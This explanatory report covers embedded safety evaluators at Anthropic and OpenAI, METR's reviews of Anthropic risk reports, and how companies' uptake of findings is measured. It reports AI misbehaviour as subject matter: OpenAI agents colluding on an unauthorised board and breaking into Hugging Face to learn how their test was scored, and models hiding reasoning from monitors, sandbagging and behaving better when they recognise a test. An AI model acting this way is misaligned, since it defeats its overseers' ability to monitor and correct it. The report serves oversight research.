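# Embedded safety evaluators and staff inside frontier AI developers, and what makes companies act on their findings

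## Embedded evaluators, in-house safety staff and what counts as uptake

An embedded evaluator works for an outside body but spends weeks or longer inside an AI developer, with access close to an employee's, to assess the developer's models and safety practices. These developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested such models remotely and shortly before release. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised them access much closer to an employee's. By late November, Anthropic had let in a first team and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations.

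The promises came after a summer in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts the break-in and the wave of similar admissions that followed. Much of what an outsider would need to judge such risks stays inside the company, including unreleased models, training records, internal test results and informal conversations among staff.

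Seeing more makes a model safer only if someone at the company accepts the evaluator's point and acts on it. A finding here is a specific problem or judgement that an evaluator or safety employee presents to the developer. Uptake is what the developer does with the finding, from acknowledging it to making a change that someone has checked. Developers have long had their own employees who produce findings, and these employees, like embedded evaluators, can be right without getting the developer to change anything.

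### Who employs them, what they see and what they decide

In-house safety staff are employees of the developer whose job is to find or reduce the risks of its models. Their reporting line, the person or body that they answer to and that decides their pay, tasks and dismissal, runs up through the company. They can follow a model from early training onwards. Their authority depends on their rank. A senior safety manager might vote on whether to release a model, while a junior researcher writes a memo to someone who has a vote.

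A visiting external evaluator works for an outside body and gets access to a model, or a set of documents, for a short fixed period. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Visiting evaluators answer to their own employer and have no say over the release. They can report what they found, within the terms they accepted.

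Embedded evaluators work among a developer's staff and on its machines, but an outside organization employs and manages them. The clearest case is at Anthropic, with staff from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Anthropic told reporters that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

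A host company still has some control over an embedded evaluator who is employed by an outside organization. Under the terms that the nonprofit research lab Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI reviews and approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The published terms give Transluce's staff no vote on a training run or a release. An embedded evaluator may therefore have less decision-making power than a mid-level safety employee, but can tell the public something about what happened inside the company, which the employee usually cannot do.

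Some arrangements fall between these roles. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, work it published in March 2026. It also reports that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI, in work published that October. Three weeks is long for a visit, but the task was limited to a single system. Duration and breadth of access are separate, and "embedded" arrangements vary considerably in both.

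### From informal tests to the pledges of September 2026

In 2023 METR, then a project called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally committed to considering the results when deciding whether to release the models. The version of GPT-4 it tested was also not the final one. METR later rejected the term "auditing" for this work and described it as informal pilots or research collaborations. Through 2024, access to models before release remained inconsistent and depended on each company's goodwill.

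It deepened over the following two years. From October 2025, METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its own case about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. The three-week stays took place in the same period. So outsiders had already worked on narrow tasks inside both companies before anyone made a public promise about it.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Among other measures, it proposed giving independent evaluators employee-level access so that they could check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did. Outlook India reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that giving evaluators employee-like access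 was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

Within days, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would lead the work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic intended to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Anthropic said the details were still open.

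On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed a White House accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices, according to NPR. This is a weaker promise than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could keep it by hosting an outside evaluator for two weeks. It is also voluntary, and NPR found no law anywhere that requires outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers.

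### What each developer has arranged

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. Some of the work had started earlier. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said colleagues had been working on a deep-access investigation at Anthropic "for the last few months". The investigation's report, published on 5 November, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

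Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews. Those in the middle receive more information, and those at the top have nearly the same access as employees. METR was then the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic had promised Accenture comparable access a month earlier, so either that access had not begun or it was more limited than announced. Anthropic has also told its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), which may matter as much as the team's laptops.

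OpenAI's programme came a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named four organisations, each with a task of its own:

- Apollo Research is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Its team of six will work within OpenAI for four months.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does), and then, under a preliminary agreement, to test the company's monitoring.
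- Transluce is to judge how good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are, in a six-week pilot from early December.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Most of these details come from announcements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thinks the four are well chosen and the programme is worth having, but that it falls short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presented it as meeting the White House accord and, he points out, did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. Goodfire's part looks to him a lot like contract work.

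The evidence supports him on access. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with anyone else who approaches them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports this, along with a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She understands that only two of the four may speak to employees at all.

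OpenAI responded in the same article that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, described the access as deep. That can be true even though OpenAI has set its limits. METR will be able to sample successive versions of the model from a frontier training run and set its own priorities within that run, which is more than visiting evaluators usually get.

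There is less to report about Google, Meta and xAI. All three signed the accord. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies with which it has previously piloted risk assessments, but those pilots are weak evidence about which evaluators are embedded there now.

### From a flaw to its correction

Suppose a model in training has learned to hide some of its mistakes from the software that monitors it. For this flaw to be corrected, someone has to notice it and report it, the report has to reach someone able to act, that person has to accept that there is a problem worth fixing, and the people responsible have to carry out the fix.

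The numbers here are invented, to show how the steps combine. Say that someone sees a given flaw with probability 0.5, that a person who has seen it reports it with probability 0.9, that a report reaches somebody able to act with probability 0.6, that this person accepts it with probability 0.7, and that the company carries out an accepted fix with probability 0.8. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so the chance that a flaw gets all the way through is their product:

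0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15

Of 100 flaws, then, about 15 are corrected. Fifty go unnoticed, five are noticed but never reported, 18 are reported but don't reach anyone able to act, about eight are reviewed but rejected, and about four are accepted but left unfixed. Although no single step after the first looks scandalous, the overall correction rate is poor.

If only the third probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so that more reports reach the right people, about 23 flaws in 100 end in a correction. That is half as many again, with no change in the evaluators' skill or the managers' receptiveness. Perfect reporting at the second step would raise the original figure only to about 17, because that step already worked well. If embedded evaluators raised the first probability, that of spotting a flaw, from 0.5 to 0.7, the original figure would rise to about 21. Raising both the first and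 third probabilities would bring it to about 32, since the gains multiply.

The arithmetic assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged, which may not hold in a company. If evaluators get a direct line to an executive and use it for everything, the executive may start to dismiss what they raise. If the acceptance rate fell from 0.7 to about 0.47, the whole benefit of the better route would disappear. The count also treats every flaw as equal, so correcting fifteen typos in a test script would count the same as training fifteen dangerous behaviours out of a model.

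Still, the chain helps interpret the arrangements at the two companies, most of which affect the first step, seeing a problem. Access to training records and raw model outputs helps evaluators do this, as do conversations with staff, who, as Von Arx told NPR, "help you find your blind spots". The rule about pre-approved contacts also affects the second step. An engineer who already knows of a flaw might hesitate to mention it to Apollo's team if OpenAI will hear of the approach before the conversation has properly begun.

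The four assessors at OpenAI differ considerably at the third step. Goodfire reports to the researchers who train the models and could alter a training run themselves. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee is much more senior but further from the work, and a report at the end of a pilot may reach it after the engineers have moved on to another model. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the committee, but the route it describes is for disagreements about access, redactions and other working conditions, rather than about whether a flaw is serious.

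Findings are hard to accept when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's. Managers can cite such ambiguity as a reason to wait, whether they simply want to delay or honestly disagree with the finding. The last step, carrying out the fix, takes engineers away from other work. Transluce's published terms set no deadline for OpenAI to respond to a finding.

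### Five measures of uptake

People who say that a company "acted on" an evaluator's findings may mean any of five things:

- Acknowledged: the developer confirms that it has received the finding and understood it.
- Accepted: the developer agrees that there is a problem and undertakes to do something.
- Carried out: the developer has made the change.
- Checked: someone has tested whether the change works, ideally someone other than the people who made it.
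- Attributable: the change would not have happened, or would have come later, without the evaluator.

Acceptance is the easiest to quote as a rate, but the rate depends on the denominator and can mislead even when no one intends it to. In the invented example above, the people able to act accept 70 per cent of the reports that reach them. That is 42 per cent of what evaluators and staff report, because many reports never arrive, and 19 per cent of the flaws that exist. A company could publish the first figure in good faith, but it could not calculate the last, which depends on counting flaws that no one has seen.

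The rate also makes the wrong evaluator look better. In another invented example, Evaluator A raises ten points, all of which the safety team wanted to act on anyway and was glad to have outside support for. Evaluator B raises forty, many of them unwelcome.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings raised | 10 | 40 |
| Acknowledged | 10 | 36 |
| Accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Carried out | 9 | 12 |
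| Checked | 9 | 9 |
| Attributable, among those checked | 1 | 7 |

A's acceptance rate is 100 per cent and B's is 40, but B is responsible for seven working changes and A for one. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back, and who knows that the developer or the press will look at the acceptance rate, has a reason to become more like A. The evaluator can do this without distorting any result, by leaving awkward points off the list.

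Some of B's 24 refusals may have been sound, because the finding was mistaken or was right but not worth the effort of fixing. A developer that accepted every finding would waste effort and might make its models worse. Readers can't tell sound refusals from convenient ones by the rate alone; they need to see each finding alongside the developer's reasons. A summary that METR published in October 2025 partly meets this need for gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download. It sets out METR's recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for the models and what OpenAI did in response.

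Checking that a fix works is an important step. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle in which tests lead to fixes and fixes lead to more tests before a developer decides on release. An evaluator whose six weeks end before the fix is ready can't test it. The developer's own staff or a later evaluator may then check the fix, or it may go unchecked.

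Attribution is the hardest of the five because it requires guessing what the company would have done without the evaluator. In-house staff may have known about the flaw for months but lacked the standing to get it fixed. In that case, the evaluator's influence was in getting someone to listen, which a count of new discoveries would miss. Apollo, METR and Transluce will all examine how well OpenAI detects misaligned behaviour, alongside the company's own safety teams. If two of them report the same gap and OpenAI closes it, each could fairly claim the change, and adding up their claims would count it twice.

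## What outsiders have found inside AI developers and what changed

METR's six-person team has had employee-like access to Anthropic only since October 2026. The evidence on what a developer does with outsiders' findings comes from other work METR has done since October 2025, mostly at Anthropic and always on different terms.

### What the team at Anthropic can see and whom it can ask

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team, so the team can take a question straight to the engineer who ran an experiment. Apollo's team at OpenAI would first have to check whether that engineer was on the approved list. Anthropic's encouragement doesn't guarantee that these conversations are private, though, and an engineer who expects a manager to hear about one may say only what the manager already knows. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed that developers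 let evaluators interview staff in private, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, which is the internal design of the network. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

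How much these exclusions matter depends on the question. An evaluator studying a model in training can probably do without customer data, but one studying misuse needs it, because the evidence is in customers' conversations. After a serious incident, some of the frankest writing about what went wrong may be in confidential exchanges with lawyers, which privilege covers. Architecture also matters for safety. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a new design that let a model reason more without writing it down would weaken that check. An evaluator who couldn't see the design would have to infer the change from the model's behaviour or rely on someone at Anthropic to mention it.

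METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work either, Clubic reports. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but it stops the six team members from taking a hard question to a METR colleague who might know the answer.

Anthropic's three tiers differ in publication rights as well as access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier can publish without it. Anthropic can still require redactions in the middle tier, which the evaluators may challenge in public. METR, in the top tier, has publication rights similar to the middle tier's, so moving from the middle to the top mainly brings more access.

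SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Accenture's Faculty is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing, among other things. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. NDTV reports that Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access.

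### Six people in a company of thousands

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice behind them. Evaluators with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee, and he expects six people who are also designing their own tests to spend most of their capacity keeping up. In the security audits he has seen, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time for, and the client is wrongly reassured about the rest.

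Others in the same article were more positive. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called it the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security stressed that outsiders can discover much more when they see how a company reached its answers. Neither disputed Krell's point about numbers.

The published record gives some idea of how much work outside review involves. Anthropic's August risk report alone runs to 186 pages, according to the cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders have reviewed it in parts, with METR publishing a review of one section on 20 October and of another on 5 November, roughly ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. Anthropic's internal messages and training records, unlike the report, are not organised for readers.

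Some invented numbers show what a small team's silence is worth. Suppose that 40 areas of a company's work bear on safety, that four of them contain a serious problem, and that the team has time for six. If it picks the six at random, it misses all four problems when they all fall among the 34 areas it didn't examine:

34/40 × 33/39 × 32/38 × 31/37 ≈ 0.51

In a company with four serious problems, the team would find none of them half the time. Doubling the team's coverage to 12 areas would cut the chance of missing all four to about 22 per cent, and a reliable tip from an engineer about one of them would cut it to zero.

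Evaluators don't choose what to examine at random if staff talk to them, so Anthropic's encouragement to share information may improve coverage as much as extra people would. But staff can only pass on what they have noticed. In the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, that went unnoticed for eleven months even though the company has thousands of employees.

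Krell's own test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. METR should have enough money for this, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A problem reported by the team at its present size deserves as much attention as one reported by a team of sixty. If the team reports no problems in an area, that means little unless readers know it looked there. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limits of its work openly, which would show readers what the team examined.

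### The pilot review of 2025

METR's first published review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, covered sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own does something that later contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's reviewers worked from what Anthropic sent them and from calls with key employees, and were not embedded in the company, according to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

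Anthropic did send substantial material, however, including the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and followed up on the answers. It asked how the company had checked that its monitoring was accurate, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it.

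METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that a model might not need to write out a simple bad intention, so monitors that read its written reasoning could miss what the reviewers called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. The reviewers thought this was unlikely for Opus 4, and it only slightly lowered their confidence. They also doubted Anthropic's argument that a model would gain little by pretending to be weaker than it was, because doing so could mislead researchers about how fast models were improving.

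An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had been dropped. Some were dropped because Anthropic answered them in conversation or in writing, possibly without changing the report itself. The two sides therefore dealt with many issues before publication, but the counts don't show how often Anthropic changed its mind.

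Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. METR recommended summarising the missing evidence because its view of the risk depended partly on it. The final report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, and added some details about Opus 4.1. This change is easier to trace because METR read the revised text and describes it as a response to its recommendation, so the finding passes all five measures of uptake.

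That change was to a document, though. METR also recommended changing how Anthropic works, by tracking incidents better, running further tests and filtering training data. Those recommendations take more work to follow, and the fall in the number of listed issues doesn't show whether Anthropic followed them.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

Anthropic shared a first version of its sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, with METR on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed each separately and recommended that readers use the February review, because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews is useful because a single review of the final text would not have shown any corrections Anthropic made after hearing from METR. METR expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the March version.

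For the March review, METR had the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, a draft of another internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but raised two major objections to the argument.

The first concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous aims came largely from artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6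 for weeks without a major incident.

METR changed several of its judgements after Anthropic responded to them. METR had found a significant gap in the evidence on whether the model's training rewarded it for seeking power. It downgraded the gap to minor after Anthropic supplied more results from an automated scan of its training tasks, disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them, and explained that people had done a basic check of those. METR dropped another point after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models.

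In a third answer, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could carry out a hidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. That made METR slightly less worried about hidden tasks, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

In the first two exchanges, the outside evaluator, not the company, changed its position. Findings withdrawn after a good explanation should be counted separately from those the company accepted or refused, and a good evaluator will sometimes withdraw findings. But Anthropic gave its explanations in private correspondence and left them out of its report, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that they were good.

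METR's summaries of the February and March reviews describe the main disagreement in nearly the same words, so whatever Anthropic rewrote in those three weeks did not resolve the problem of evaluation awareness. The clearest change to a working safeguard in this period came after METR placed a researcher at Anthropic for three weeks. METR (2026) reported in March that the company had then patched some of the weaknesses found.

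### The risk report that did not support its conclusion

In May 2026 METR published a harsher verdict. It did not think that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported its conclusion that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

Once again the evidence relied on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR thought the argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly and dangerously speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research.

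METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 pointed that way and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field in the months since its release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. This matters for the next model, because a method that is right about a weak model by luck will give the same answer about a stronger one, even if that answer is wrong.

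METR again wrote two reviews, the second covering changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Anthropic had evidently accepted some of the points. Others were harder to fix than a miscounted answer, because replacing a weak survey with better evidence means running new studies, not just rewording the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, including the survey itself. Readers therefore had only the company's summary of the answers.

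METR criticized Anthropic's employee survey in March, after the February risk report had been written, so the August report was the company's first real opportunity to do better. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. It also addressed partial acceleration, the possibility that METR had found missing in May. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving at twice the speed. METR's review may have prompted this, but by August Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, so the company would have found the subject hard to leave out anyway.

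### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in after the harm had already happened. It had prepared for such work by setting out, on 28 July 2026, what questions an outside investigation of misbehaving AI agents should answer, what access it might require and how to share the results. On 26 August, it published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together during the attack. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as a partnership, a label that distinguishes it from projects with no company involvement.

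METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the agents' test was scored.

It is harder to credit METR with changes at OpenAI here than in the document reviews. After a break-in at another company, a developer's customers, the press and the police all put pressure on it, and OpenAI would have had to tighten its controls even if METR had never investigated. METR's particular contribution was its account of how the agents cooperated, so new barriers between agents would be easier to attribute to METR than a general tightening of security, though OpenAI's own investigators could also have recommended them.

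METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the United States Senate on 30 September. An outsider who can inform legislators has some influence even if the developer does nothing, and a developer that expects the outsider to do so may respond sooner.

### The publications of 5 November 2026

In May METR raised the question of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It returned to the question with far better evidence on 5 November, when it published an assessment of the speed-up and a review of what Anthropic had written about the subject in its August risk report.

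The assessment overlapped with the October embedding by two weeks, but Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its publication terms were also different and allowed Anthropic to redact anything.

METR spent about 11 weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. It received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, and records of how much code staff and AI agents produced. Its roughly 15 interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR believed that the two employees it worked with most closely were the best-informed people at the company on measuring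 the speed-up. Both spent substantial time collecting and analysing data, according to METR's account as quoted by Mowshowitz. Their help partly addresses the worry about small teams, but it also meant that METR saw much of the evidence as Anthropic's own employees presented it.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with a clear standard of success about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

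The most concrete support came from an Anthropic index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had been adding computing power for training at a faster rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In the invented example, AI would account for about seven of the nine extra points, and the year's gain without it would have been about 12. This estimate is the weaker half of the result because nobody can rerun the year at Anthropic without AI, so METR had to estimate the share from interviews, internal data and judgement.

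Staff gave much larger numbers in informal polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

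The doubling could also be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and much research work isn't easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year's growth look faster by comparison.

METR's companion review contained the most awkward finding for Anthropic. After reading the public and private versions of the August risk report, along with other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May it had criticised Anthropic for reaching a sound conclusion on thin evidence. This time it found the public account itself inaccurate, in a direction that made the company look safer. Nobody could have established this from the public report alone. The finding doesn't depend on the October estimate being exactly right, because it concerns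 what was already happening when Anthropic wrote the report. Redaction may explain some of the understatement.

McCandlish replied the same day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as a trade-off. He added that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, along with new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices. The version of his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) does not address METR's view that the public risk report had understated the acceleration.

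Anthropic acknowledged the assessment, accepted much of it, and promised further action it hasn't yet specified. It is unclear how much of this was due to METR. Anthropic had already published its own estimates, which were at least 1.5 times in the technical document for Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. But METR was already working inside the company when the September figure appeared, and its questions may have helped Anthropic refine its estimates. Amodei also called for a slowdown during the 11 weeks, well before METR had finished, but nothing published connects his call with the assessment.

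People outside Anthropic seem to have learned more from the assessment than the company did. Mowshowitz writes that it persuaded many observers that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish said the company would publish an analysis of where it stands against the policy.

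## Formal rank and reporting lines

Ajeya Cotra can tell the public that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold, but Anthropic decides how to respond. Formal rank, a person's place in the company's hierarchy, determines who takes part in such decisions. It includes several separate powers, and companies often grant some without the others.

### What rank can supply

Someone with a seat in the meeting where executives decide on a release can object before the others have committed themselves, and can reply to anyone who disputes the objection. If an outsider sends a memo instead, somebody in the meeting has to defend it. Transluce's staff have no vote at OpenAI, and Anthropic has not announced one for METR's team.

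Senior staff also learn of plans earlier. A manager who hears about a training run before it starts can build tests into it, while someone who hears about it afterwards can only test the finished model. Early access to information is where embedded evaluators come closest to parity with employees, especially METR's team at Anthropic. But plans often begin in conversations between a few executives, long before anyone writes a document that an embedded evaluator could open.

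Confirming a suspected problem and then fixing it both require control over staff and computing power. Experiments on the largest models need chips that product teams also want. An embedded evaluator can direct a few colleagues from the same outside body but must ask the host company for everything else.

The right to stop a release has most of its effect without being used, because a product manager who expects a safety officer to block a risky launch has reason to ask for advice while the plan can still change. Its strength depends on who can overrule it. If the chief executive can reverse a block the same afternoon, the officer can only force the chief executive to make the decision personally, which is useful but much weaker. The published terms give embedded evaluators neither the power to block a release nor the power to force the chief executive to decide.

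An embedded evaluator may be better protected from dismissal than an employee, because OpenAI can't fire someone who works for Transluce. But the pilot lasts only six weeks, so if OpenAI found an evaluator inconvenient, it could wait for the pilot to end. Transluce would then have more to lose than the evaluator.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks offer a better test of whether rank matters than AI developers do, because dozens of them went through the same shock in 2007 and 2008 with risk officers of different standing. A chief risk officer oversees risk across the whole bank and is supposed to restrain traders and executives whose bonuses depend on this year's profit. Those bonuses give them a reason to take bets that usually make a little money and occasionally lose a lot. But a bank can appoint a risk officer with no real power, merely to satisfy its regulators.

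Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether the officer's standing made any difference. The *Journal of Finance* published their study the following year. They covered 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings they collected six facts about each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009:

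- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer of the company;
- whether that person was among its five best-paid executives;
- the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

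They combined the six items into one index using principal component analysis, which weights items by how closely they vary together, so the researchers did not have to choose the weights. A chief risk officer was present in about 81 per cent of the yearly observations, but had executive rank in only 40 per cent and was among the five highest paid in 21 per cent. The index does not cover whom the officer reported to or whether the officer could veto a trade.

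The main outcome was tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5 per cent of trading days each year. The mean across banks and years was 4.7 per cent.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 came through the crisis better. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and a return on assets that was higher by 89 per cent of the sample average. That last figure is probably so large because the average bank earned so little in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to calmer times.

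Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same increase in the index was associated with tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower, depending on the statistical model. That would lower a bank's average loss on its worst days from 4.7 per cent to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent, which is useful but not enough to save a bank that was about to fail.

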